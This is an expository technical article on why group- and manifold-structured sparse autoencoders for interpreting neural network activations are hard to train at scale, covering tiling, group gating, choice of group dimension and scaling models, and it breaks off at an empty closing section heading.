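# Why dictionaries of subspaces and manifolds are hard to train at scale

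## From single directions to groups of directions

Structured-sparsity dictionaries are tools for interpreting neural networks. At each layer, a network computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. A structured-sparsity dictionary breaks that vector into a few parts from a large learned set. Each part is a small subspace, region or module within which a concept can vary. The method descends from the sparse autoencoder, in which every part is a single direction. The largest sparse autoencoders have millions of directions. The structured versions mostly date from 2026 and remain far smaller, partly because they are harder to train.

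A single coordinate of an activation seldom means much on its own. The dimension d of an activation is 768 in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, but language models like these seem to represent many more than d concepts by giving them overlapping directions, so each coordinate responds to many unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for a dictionary, which is a set of directions, usually many more than d, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given activation. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Allowing only a few terms narrows these down, ideally to a list of concepts a person can read.

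### The flat sparse autoencoder

A flat sparse autoencoder (flat SAE) learns such a dictionary from activations alone, without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4. For an activation x and a dictionary of n directions, their version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(E(x - c)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c .$$

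The encoder E is an n × d matrix that turns x into n scores, one per direction, and c is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D is a d × n matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. It multiplies each remaining score by its column and adds the results. Training adjusts E, D and c to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Only the columns for the k remaining scores contribute to the sum, so only they get a training signal from that input.

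The older recipe passes the scores through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss instead of fixing k. This L1 penalty pushes weak scores to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones, and researchers must tune λ to get the sparsity they want. Gao and colleagues preferred TopK for both reasons. A third option, JumpReLU, sets a score to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that direction. The SAEs that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses to study multilingual models have some 10,000 to 100,000 directions, with hundreds active at once.

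In all of these, the scores that are kept are always or almost always positive. A direction is either off or on to some degree, and the dictionary records only that one number about the concept.

### What goes wrong with a circle

Some concepts need more than one number to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts by clustering the directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B and looking at what each cluster reconstructs. The standard example is the days of the week, whose activations lie around a ring in calendar order. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) moved Mistral-7B's activation around this ring, which changed the probabilities the model gave to day names.

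If the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, and a flat SAE has a single direction pointing at Monday, then Monday scores 1. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The other four days have negative scores, which a ReLU sets to zero.

Two perpendicular directions would cover the whole plane if their weights could be negative. With non-negative weights, covering the plane takes at least three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, or four if training produces the plus and minus ends of two axes. That number of entries is manageable, but nothing in the dictionary marks them as belonging together.

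Training may also not stop at four directions. A unit vector halfway between two perpendicular directions needs a weight of 0.71 on each, for an L1 norm of 1.41, while a new direction pointing straight at it needs a single weight of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this result. When activations are spread evenly over a sphere in the feature's subspace and λ is small enough, adding any direction in that subspace other than the basis directions lowers the best achievable L1 loss, even though the extra direction doesn't expand what the dictionary can represent.

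Their proof does not cover TopK, where the pressure comes from the limit on active directions. Suppose this limit leaves only one direction for the circle. With N evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is sin(π/N) from its reconstruction, so keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 32 directions, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes 315. This growth applies to concepts that vary continuously, whereas seven fixed points need at most seven directions. For a feature that fills a patch of a sphere in m dimensions and can use only k < m directions at a time, Dalili and Mahdavi showed that the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$ as the permitted error ε shrinks. Once k reaches m, a basis of m signed directions reconstructs the feature exactly.

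Tiling means covering one continuous concept with many narrow units, and it can occur even when an SAE has enough active columns to avoid it. In a synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi embedded a circle in 64 dimensions with 5% noise and trained dictionaries of 256 columns. The TopK SAE had four active columns per input, twice what a plane needs, but still gave separate arcs of the circle to separate columns. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish capturing a manifold (a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle) with one compact set of directions from capturing it by tiling. They found that SAEs trained on language models tend to produce a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution.

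Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that a set of SAE features can together reconstruct a curved manifold that no single feature covers. But finding that set takes extra computation after training, whereas a group dictionary is meant to learn the sets during training.

### A group dictionary, step by step

The dictionary now has G groups, each with b decoder columns, so G × b columns in all. The forward pass has three steps.

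The encoder is still linear, but its output comes in G short vectors, or codes, of length b:

$$z_g = E_g x + e_g, \qquad g = 1, \dots, G,$$

where $E_g$ is a b × d matrix and $e_g$ an optional offset.

The gate computes the norm of each code, $\|z_g\| = \sqrt{z_{g,1}^2 + \dots + z_{g,b}^2}$, and keeps the set S of the k groups with the largest norms. The codes of the groups in S pass through unchanged, including their signs, and all other codes become zero.

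The decoder adds up what the selected groups contribute:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g ,$$

where $D_g$ is the d × b matrix holding the group's columns. The loss is again $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. With b = 1 this is a flat SAE with signed weights.

In a small example, d = 4, G = 3, b = 2 and k = 1, and the activation is x = (0.6, −0.8, 0.1, 0.2). There are no offsets, and each group's encoder is the transpose of its decoder, so each group's code holds the dot products of x with its decoder's two columns.

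| Group | Decoder columns | Code | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.60, −0.80) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.22 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0.49, −0.42) | 0.65 |

The gate keeps group 1, so the reconstruction is (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) and the squared error is 0.05. The norm, 1.00, gives the strength of the concept, and the code gives its position in the plane. If the concept were the days of the week, that position would give the day.

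A ReLU inside the group would have turned −0.80 into zero and raised the error to 0.69. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) leave the ReLU out in *Structuring Sparsity* because it makes the codes non-negative, which confines a group to a cone, a wedge-shaped part of its subspace.

Raising k to 2 in the same example increases the error from 0.05 to about 0.53. The gate adds group 3, which has the second-largest norm but overlaps group 1 and mostly repeats its contribution. Adding group 2 instead would have brought the error to zero. A trained encoder need not be the transpose of the decoder, so it can learn to avoid this problem by giving group 3 a smaller code on such inputs. But the gate still ranks groups by norm in a single pass, without checking what remains unexplained. Finding the best set of groups is NP-hard in general, as Fel and colleagues note, so every practical design uses some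 shortcut.

### Replacing the hard gate with a penalty

One shortcut drops the fixed k and adds a penalty to the loss, as the L1 recipe does for flat SAEs. The group-lasso penalty is the sum of the groups' norms:

$$\lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|z_g\| .$$

With b = 1, the group lasso penalty reduces to the L1 penalty. For larger b, it penalizes all directions within a group equally. The code (0.6, −0.8) has a penalty of 1.4 under L1 and 1.0 under group lasso, while (1, 0) has a penalty of 1.0 under both. Within a group, aligning an extra column with a point therefore no longer lowers the penalty, but setting whole groups to zero still does.

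Designs with this penalty usually pair it with a soft threshold. A code whose norm is below a threshold θ becomes zero, and any other code is multiplied by $1 - \theta/\|z_g\|$. With θ = 0.3 in the example above, group 2's code becomes zero, group 1's shrinks to 70% of its original norm, and group 3's shrinks to 54%. Two groups stay active, whereas k = 1 would have allowed only one. The number of active groups varies from input to input, but the threshold also shrinks the surviving codes, a side effect that L1 has in a flat SAE too.

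Both approaches assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each on its own low-dimensional manifold. Fel and colleagues tested three group designs on artificial data with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and each sample was the sum of four factors. The researchers measured how much of a factor's variance its best-matching group could reconstruct. The three designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, against a ceiling of 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting columns as each factor had dimensions. The test favors the groups because the data obey their assumption exactly, and 128 factors is very few. It does show that the architecture and its training can work when the assumption holds.

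### The designs

Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA), from Dalili and Mahdavi, use the hard norm gate and add a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each group's combined map $D_g E_g$. The penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group, so b acts as an upper limit on its dimension. Their main GPT-2 run has G = 4,096, b = 6 and k = 20, which gives 24,576 columns with 120 active.

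Fel and colleagues propose three Block-Sparse Featurizers (BSFs), which they trained mainly on the vision model DINOv3. The vanilla BSF uses the forward pass above, with separate encoder and decoder matrices. The Grassmannian BSF forces the columns within each group to be perpendicular unit vectors, and uses the decoder's transpose as its encoder, with one learned scale factor for the whole dictionary. The group lasso BSF replaces the hard gate with the penalty and a learned soft threshold for each group.

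The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) comes from classical statistics. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It covers activation space with G Gaussian regions, and region g generates an activation as

$$x = \mu_g + W_g z + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_g$ is the region's centre and the b columns of $W_g$ span the directions in which it mainly varies. Training maximises the probability of the observed activations. For a new activation the model computes responsibilities, the probabilities that each region produced it, and these add up to 1. MFA thus assumes one region per activation, where the other designs assume a sum of several groups.

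Each unit in SMixAE, Francel's 2026 mixture of small autoencoders, is a small nonlinear module called an expert. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a linear map and a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero), splits the result among the experts, and projects each expert's share to a code of length b. The gate keeps the codes with the largest norms across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs may use more experts than others. Each selected expert then expands its code, and a shared decoder produces the reconstruction.

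### What grouping adds

A flat SAE with TopK requires choosing the dictionary size and k. Grouping adds a third setting, the group size b, which is tied to the other two. For example, 24,576 columns can make 4,096 groups of six or 12,288 groups of two, and choosing between them means making an assumption about how many concepts there are and how much each one varies. Nobody knows the right b in advance, and it need not be the same for every concept.

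Flat SAEs already suffer from directions that never fire, but a dead group takes b columns out of use. Other failures have no counterpart in a single direction. A collapsed group fires but varies along fewer dimensions than it has. In the worst case it varies along only one, and then it uses b columns to represent what a flat SAE could represent with one. Duplicated groups learn the same subspace or split one concept between them, which recreates tiling at the level of groups. The axes inside a group are arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction, so the coordinates of a code have no fixed meaning. MFA in particular has difficulty with activations that really are sums. Every design also has to compute codes or probabilities for all G units before it can discard most of them, and this computation grows with the dictionary even when k stays small.

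## Choosing the dimension of a group

Training dictionaries with several values of b and keeping the one with the lowest reconstruction error fails as a way to choose b, because the value that gives the lowest error depends on what else is held fixed.

Reconstruction error always favors the largest group size tried. With G and k fixed, a dictionary with b = 4 can reproduce any dictionary with b = 3 by leaving one column per group unused, so the lowest achievable error never rises with b. Larger groups also have more numbers with which to describe each activation. At k = 16, they have 48 when b = 3 and 64 when b = 4. Fel and colleagues found that the share of variance explained on held-out activations from the vision model DINOv3 rose with b for all three BSF designs, as it did with G and k.

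If the number of active columns, k × b, stays fixed instead, the order reverses. A flat SAE can combine any 120 of its columns, whereas a dictionary with b = 6 has to take them in sets of six. Dalili and Mahdavi compared group sizes on GPT-2, using dictionaries with 12,288 columns, 120 of them active. They replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how well it still predicted the next token. On their scale, the CE score, 100% means no degradation and 0% is as bad as setting the activations to zero. The score fell from 99.0% at b = 2 to 98.4% at b = 8. The difference is small, but a larger group never scored higher at any of the four sparsity levels they tested.

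Concept detection scores don't settle the choice of dimension either. Fel and colleagues searched for the single group that best detects each ImageNet class, and the score generally improved with b. But each detector uses a direction within its group that is fitted to the class, and a larger group offers more directions to choose from, which could itself raise the score.

### Counting bits instead of errors

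Fel and colleagues therefore used minimum description length, which treats a dictionary as a compression scheme. By this criterion, the best dictionary is the one that transmits an activation to a given accuracy in the fewest bits. Larger groups are penalized for the extra numbers they use, because those numbers take bits to transmit.

The sweep on DINOv3 (d = 768) covered nine values of b from 1 to 32, four values of G from 4,096 to 32,768, and k = 8, 16, 32 and 64. It excluded combinations with more than 160,000 columns or more than 400 active coordinates, which left 96 configurations for each of the three designs, or 288 training runs.

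To decide how accurate the transmission had to be, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the unrounded activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounding error reached about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to about 10%. The main results use the 20% level.

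The description length of an activation has four terms:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \tfrac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

The support term, $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$, is the number of bits needed to specify which k of the G groups are active. With G = 4,096 groups of dimension b = 4 and k = 16, it is 148 bits. A flat SAE with the same 16,384 columns and the same 64 active coordinates needs $\log_2\binom{16384}{64}$, which is 600 bits. Grouping saves 452 bits because each group index selects four columns at once.

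The code term counts the bits needed to encode the coordinates inside the active groups. A coordinate with variance σ² and permitted error δ takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\delta)$ bits whenever its group fires. That is 2 bits when the variance is 15 times δ, half a bit when the two are equal, and almost none when the variance is far below δ. The residual term applies the same formula to whatever the groups fail to reconstruct, and it is added for every activation.

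The dictionary term is the number of bits needed to describe the subspaces, divided by the number of activations that use them, N. Specifying a b-dimensional subspace takes b(d − b) numbers, at $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits each. For 32,768 groups of dimension four, that is about 100 million numbers, which add 1.5 bits per activation when N is one billion and 116 bits when N is ten million. The best b therefore depends partly on how much data the dictionary will describe.

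Raising b shrinks the residual but increases the code and dictionary terms, and the best b balances these effects. The support term doesn't affect the best b, because it depends only on G and k, which the sweep holds fixed. At b = 1 the dictionary is flat and has G columns, a third as many as at b = 3, the next value in the sweep. Some of the groups' advantage over the flat dictionary may come from their greater size, although the code and dictionary terms do penalize that.

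### What the sweep recommends

For the Grassmannian design, the description was shortest when the group dimension b was between 2 and 4. For the vanilla design, the best value was 1, 2 or 3, so single directions were best in some settings. Group lasso worked with the largest groups but left more unexplained. For all three designs, the best group dimension fell as G grew. Fel and colleagues call the minima shallow and the grid coarse, and they trust the overall trend more than any particular value of b.

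The drop with growing G matters for anyone who wants a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues explain a related trend, the shrinking advantage of groups in reconstruction, by noting that a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small groups. That may be an efficient way to describe activations, but it splits concepts that groups were meant to keep whole. The limit of 160,000 columns also restricted what the sweep could find. At G = 32,768 it included no b above 4, and b = 32 appeared in only one combination per design, with G = 4,096 and k = 8.

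*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of the criterion, on networks that predict how a road scene will develop and plan the car's movements. With 1,024 groups and k = 64, the paper compares b = 4, 8, 16 and 32 at a middle layer of each of three networks. The description was shortest at b = 4 in every case, including all 216 variations tried in how its length was calculated, such as how much storing the dictionary added to the total. This supports small groups over large ones, but it doesn't show whether 4 is better than 2 or 3, because 4 was the smallest value tested.

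Reconstruction in the same experiment mostly improved as b increased, but for one network it peaked at b = 16, or at b = 8 when Tao and colleagues measured differences between neighboring image patches or successive moments. Going from 1,024 groups to 2,048 or 4,096 didn't improve reconstruction on any network. These dictionaries had only 2,400 training updates on 800 scenes, so the larger ones were probably undertrained. A peak in reconstruction can therefore depend on the amount of training, so it is no better a guide to choosing b than a curve that keeps rising.

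### How many dimensions a group uses

Another approach is to give each group more dimensions than it should need and see how many it uses. This requires a way to count dimensions when some matter more than others.

Stable rank is the total variance of a group's codes divided by the variance along its strongest axis. If a group of dimension b = 4 has variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, its stable rank is 8/4 = 2. Effective rank gives more weight to weak axes. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, which is 3.4 for the same group. Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies along one axis and b when it is spread evenly. Utilization is the effective rank divided by b, here 0.84.

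In the DINOv3 sweep, the mean stable rank leveled off between two and four, averaging about three, even when groups had 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this is unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world, though they don't consider the number final. The runs with 16-dimensional groups all used the narrower dictionaries, which had at most 8,192 groups, with at most 16 active.

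At b = 16, utilization was roughly 0.6 to 0.66 for the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, or an effective rank of about ten. For group lasso it was 0.17, or an effective rank below three.

A group can have a stable rank of three and an effective rank of ten if it has a few strong axes and many weak ones. For example, if one axis carries a third of the variance and fifteen others share the rest equally, the stable rank is exactly 3 and the effective rank is 11.5, even though no set of three axes stands out. The weak axes could hold real detail, fragments of other concepts or noise, and neither measure distinguishes these possibilities. Group lasso discards most of the weak axes, but it also leaves a larger residual, so some of what it discards was probably worth keeping.

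### Does an average of three justify one b?

Even a reliable average wouldn't show that every group should have three dimensions. In the artificial data that Fel and colleagues used to test their designs, half of the factors are straight and need one column each, while the other half are curved and need two or three. The average is just under two, but only about one factor in seven needs exactly two.

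The number of columns a concept needs can also exceed the number of ways in which it varies. A single number specifies a position on a circle or a helix, but the circle spans two dimensions and the helix spans three. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that b is only an upper bound on a feature's intrinsic dimension.

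In a group that Fel and colleagues trained on the older vision model InceptionV1, the stable rank is well below the number of dimensions needed to capture most of the variance. The group responds to curved lines and represents their orientation, a single angle. As a curve turns through a full circle, the group's contribution traces one loop in one plane, two in another and three in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so it takes six dimensions to capture 89%. Yet the stable rank is at most 3.4, because some axis in the first plane must carry at least half of that plane's 59%. Setting b = 3 based on the stable rank would cover only half of the six dimensions.

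A group that is too large for one concept can take in several. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports that in Grassmannian BSFs trained with b = 3 on similar artificial data, up to three unrelated straight-line features shared one group. Such a group uses one of the k places instead of the three that separate groups would use, but its norm no longer indicates which of the features is present.

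The natural remedy is to mix sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a dictionary of 128 groups with one dimension, 38 with two and 90 with three, and hoped that training would match them to the right features. It failed with every selection rule they tried:

- With the ordinary norm gate, three-dimensional groups won too often, because their norms are larger on average. Most of the segments ended up in them.
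- Dividing each norm by √b had the opposite effect, and one-dimensional groups won too often.
- Subtracting a charge proportional to b from each norm also failed.
- So did replacing the fixed k with learned thresholds and a penalty on the number of active units.

A simple example shows how the √b rule overcorrects. A single column and a three-dimensional group can both perfectly represent a straight-line feature of strength 1, but after the group's score is divided by √3, the column scores 1 and the group scores 0.58. If the feature instead fills three dimensions evenly, the column captures only a root-mean-square 0.58 of it. The group's score after the division is also 0.58, so the two tie even though the group should score higher.

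A penalty proportional to b has better theoretical support. Fel and colleagues derive group sparsity from a probability model in which the penalty for activating a group includes the logarithm of the volume its codes can occupy. This logarithm grows roughly in proportion to b. The penalty fails in practice, which suggests that the problem is in training as well as in the scoring. Jerpelea and Ananthram's measurements showed that a mixed dictionary with the right assignment of features to groups would have a lower loss than the uniform one, but gradient descent didn't reach it.

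Tao and colleagues tried a more flexible version, in which each group can use its first one, two or four coordinates on a given input and learned corrections make the scores comparable. Explained variance fell slightly, from 0.670 to 0.660 on their small dataset and from 0.755 to 0.747 on the large one, though some loss is expected when groups use fewer coordinates. Agreement with labeled objects and relations in the road scenes rose a little on the small dataset and fell on the large one, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

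### A generous b with a penalty

In SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi give all groups the same generous b and rely on the nuclear-norm penalty to trim it. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G}\|D_g E_g\|_* .$$

The d × d matrix $D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the group's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it passes on each of its main directions, and at most b of them are nonzero. The penalty on their sum pushes weak dimensions toward zero, as an L1 penalty does with weak scores. Like the norm gate, this penalty favors no particular axes inside the group.

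A simplified calculation for one direction in one group shows the effect. Suppose the group fires on a fraction p of inputs, on which the activations have mean square s² along the direction. If the group passes the direction on with strength w, the direction contributes $p s^2(1-w)^2 + \lambda w$ to the loss. This is smallest at $w = 1 - \lambda/(2ps^2)$, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2 and a group that always fires, a direction with s² = 1 keeps 90% of its strength, one with s² = 0.2 keeps half, and one with s² = 0.1 keeps none.

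Because of the factor p, a group that fires on one input in ten would lose even the direction with s² = 1. The penalty can't distinguish between a dimension that a common concept doesn't need and one that a rare concept needs, so a single λ is unlikely to suit groups that fire at very different rates.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the penalty works in an idealized case with a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in m dimensions. The groups have b ≥ m, and only one group can be active per input. If λ is positive but below t²/m, every global minimum of the loss sends almost all inputs to one group, whose map spans exactly the feature's subspace. Splitting the feature between groups would raise the loss, because each group's share of the inputs would still vary in all m directions, and each group would be penalized for all of them. The proof does not cover sums of several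 features or show that training finds the global minimum.

Their synthetic test does use sums, with each activation combining eight of 128 features that have one to eight dimensions each. The dictionary had 128 groups, with b = 10 and k = 8. The researchers matched groups to features and counted how many singular values of $D_g E_g$ were needed for their squares to add up to 90% of the total. They also call this count the effective rank, but it differs from the entropy measure of the same name in the DINOv3 study.

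| | Rank for one-dimensional features | Rank for eight-dimensional features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, a group's rank barely depended on the dimension of its feature. The ranks for a straight line and an eight-dimensional subspace differed by only one. The penalty widened this gap to 3.7 and made reconstruction slightly worse. But a rank of 4.2 is still far too high for a one-dimensional feature, so the ranks can be used to order features by complexity, but not to determine their true dimensions.

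The method also replaces the choice of dimension with the choice of λ. Dalili and Mahdavi set λ to 300 in this test and 0.5 in their main GPT-2 comparison, so a value that works in one setting offers little guidance for the next. The penalty doesn't free any columns either, because a group that needs two dimensions still stores all b. Computing the nuclear norm also takes time.

### The price of a wrong choice

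When b is too small, a concept takes up several groups, leaving fewer for other concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi showed this with 256 artificial features of up to 16 dimensions, four of them present in each activation, and with the penalty switched off. At b = 16 and k = 4, a 16-dimensional feature occupied 1.2 groups on average, and the dictionary explained 95.6% of its variance. At b = 8, with k still 4, it occupied 2.1 groups and the explained variance fell to 83.0%. For one-dimensional features, explained variance fell from 97.8% to 91.6%, presumably because the larger features took groups they needed. The dictionary with b = 8 also had half as many active coordinates, so group size isn't the only cause.

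On GPT-2, reducing b from 6 to 2 increased absorption, which happens when the units that normally represent a feature stay weak or silent and other units represent it instead. With 24,576 columns and 120 active, mean absorption rose from 11.3% to 13.9% on a benchmark that tests the first letter of a word, and from 23.9% to 43.4% on one that tests ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colors and countries.

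A smaller dictionary, with 12,288 columns and 120 active, gave a less consistent result. The table's last column shows how often a classifier correctly identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, from groups totaling at most 24 dictionary columns.

| b | G | k | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Member identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,144 | 60 | 12.3% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
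| 4 | 3,072 | 30 | 14.7% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 20 | 15.1% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 1,536 | 15 | 13.2% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Large groups do much better on family absorption here, whereas first letters show no clear trend and, if anything, do best at b = 2. The first-letter result makes sense if the first letter of a word needs only one or two dimensions. The family result calls for some caution because the test scores each group as one unit, so raising b makes every unit larger and leaves fewer other units active that could absorb anything. Even so, with 240 active columns, family absorption was higher at b = 8 (50.5%) than at b = 6 (36.6%). Members were easiest to identify at intermediate group sizes.

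When b is too large, the same number of columns makes fewer groups, and unrelated concepts may share one. This can be hard to detect in a real model. In the main GPT-2 dictionary, with b = 6, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its subspace. The group could represent a single concept of calendar time or four concepts that share a subspace. Neither reconstruction error nor description length can distinguish these two cases.

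### From images to text

Both description-length sweeps and the stable-rank measurements used models that process images. Jerpelea and Ananthram also settled on b = 3 after trying many configurations on DINOv3 and on CLIP, which is trained on images and captions. If groups have about three dimensions because pictures show a three-dimensional world, there is no reason to expect the same number for text. Fel and colleagues suspect that a sum of independent groups is the wrong model for language altogether.

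Work on language models has used larger values. Dalili and Mahdavi chose 6 dimensions for GPT-2 and 8 for Mistral-7B, and Shafran and colleagues gave every region of their mixture of factor analyzers 10. The researchers chose these values and did not measure them. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in raw GPT-2 activations. They needed 14 for prompts containing terms for times and dates and 33 for prompts containing place names. Those counts cover whole families of words in varied sentences, so a single concept may need far fewer dimensions.

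## How many groups, and how much data they need

With a fixed number of decoder columns, increasing the group size b reduces the number of groups, so if each group learns one concept, the dictionary misses more concepts. A grouped SAE can still find more concepts than a flat SAE if the flat SAE uses more than b columns per concept.

### New features or finer tiling

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model the training of a flat SAE as a problem of dividing columns among features. They adapt a model that Brill published in 2024 of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that each column serves a single feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the losses on separate features simply add up. If feature i is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations and gets $n_i$ of the n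 columns, the total loss is

$$L(n) = \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n .$$

The model then assumes two power laws, with the features sorted from most to least frequent:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i) \propto n_i^{-\beta} .$$

A large α means frequencies drop quickly down the list. A small β means extra columns on the same feature keep reducing its loss slowly, even when it already has many.

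The easy case is a feature that is either on or off. One column reconstructs it and a second adds nothing, so the best allocation for an SAE with $n$ columns is one column for each of the $n$ most frequent features. The SAE then finds $n$ features, and the total loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

If the features are manifolds, a new column can either pick up a new feature or tile an old one more finely. At the best allocation, one more column is worth the same on every feature, which gives $n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. The outcome depends on whether this exponent is steeper than −1:

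| | α < β | β < α |
|---|---|---|
| Where most columns go | the long tail of rarer features | the few most common features |
| Total loss | $\propto n^{-\alpha}$ | $\propto n^{-\beta}$ |
| Features found | $\propto n$ | $\propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as $n^{0.7}$, so multiplying the number of columns by ten only multiplies the number of features found by about five.

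A single manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated the allocation with α = 0.5, where the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million columns found only 3 million features. A rough calculation gives the same figure. The last of the $n_1$ columns on the manifold has to reduce the loss as much as the column on the rarest feature found, feature $i$, so $\beta n_1^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With β = 0.05 and $n_1$ close to 100 million, the left side is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and $i$ is about 3 million, which leaves the other 97% of the dictionary on the manifold.

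### Evidence from trained dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues could not determine which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows the true α or β.

To estimate α, they ranked the columns of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often each column fires. On logarithmic axes, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, and frequencies that fall so slowly would favor new features over tiling. The estimate is weak either way because, as they point out, tiling and absorption distort the relation between how often a column fires and how often a feature occurs. They also tried taking α from the scaling laws of language models, which gave values from 0.07 to 0.34.

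To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 columns, with β around 0.05. But when the points varied in their distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two columns per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, with both ReLU and JumpReLU. Concepts in real networks vary in strength too, so they consider this the best argument that manifolds don't cause runaway tiling in practice.

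The loss curves of real SAEs can't settle the question, because in this model the smaller of α and β determines how fast the total loss falls. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) fitted such curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of two models. The exponent varied from layer to layer, and the dimension and curvature of the activations predicted it better than depth did. This hints that the measured exponent is β, since a manifold's shape doesn't directly affect how often features occur. But Zaher and colleagues think curvature acts largely by leaving an error that extra columns barely reduce, which flattens the curve and makes the exponent look smaller. The wider SAEs also had different training budgets.

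Their test on 150 artificial manifolds separates the effects of dimension and curvature. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast extra columns reduced the error, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. So a group that matches a manifold's dimension addresses the slow rate, but it also needs enough columns to span the directions the manifold curves into.

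Comparing the columns gives more direct evidence. If thousands of them tiled a low-dimensional manifold, each would be nearly parallel to its neighbors. Michaud and colleagues found few such columns in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 columns whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbor exceeded 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined, those neighbors never fired. This check could miss tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds. Among 10,000 random directions in an eight-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor is typically about 0.94, which is below the 0.97 threshold.

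Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the columns of published SAEs into clusters and compared the number of columns in each cluster with the number of principal components that capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio of columns to components was 2.2 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral-7B. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B needed well over one column per dimension to reconstruct a manifold. For calendar years, many columns responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others represented the decade. Tiling does occur in real SAEs, but none of these measurements shows thousands of columns on one concept.

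### What the model implies for groups

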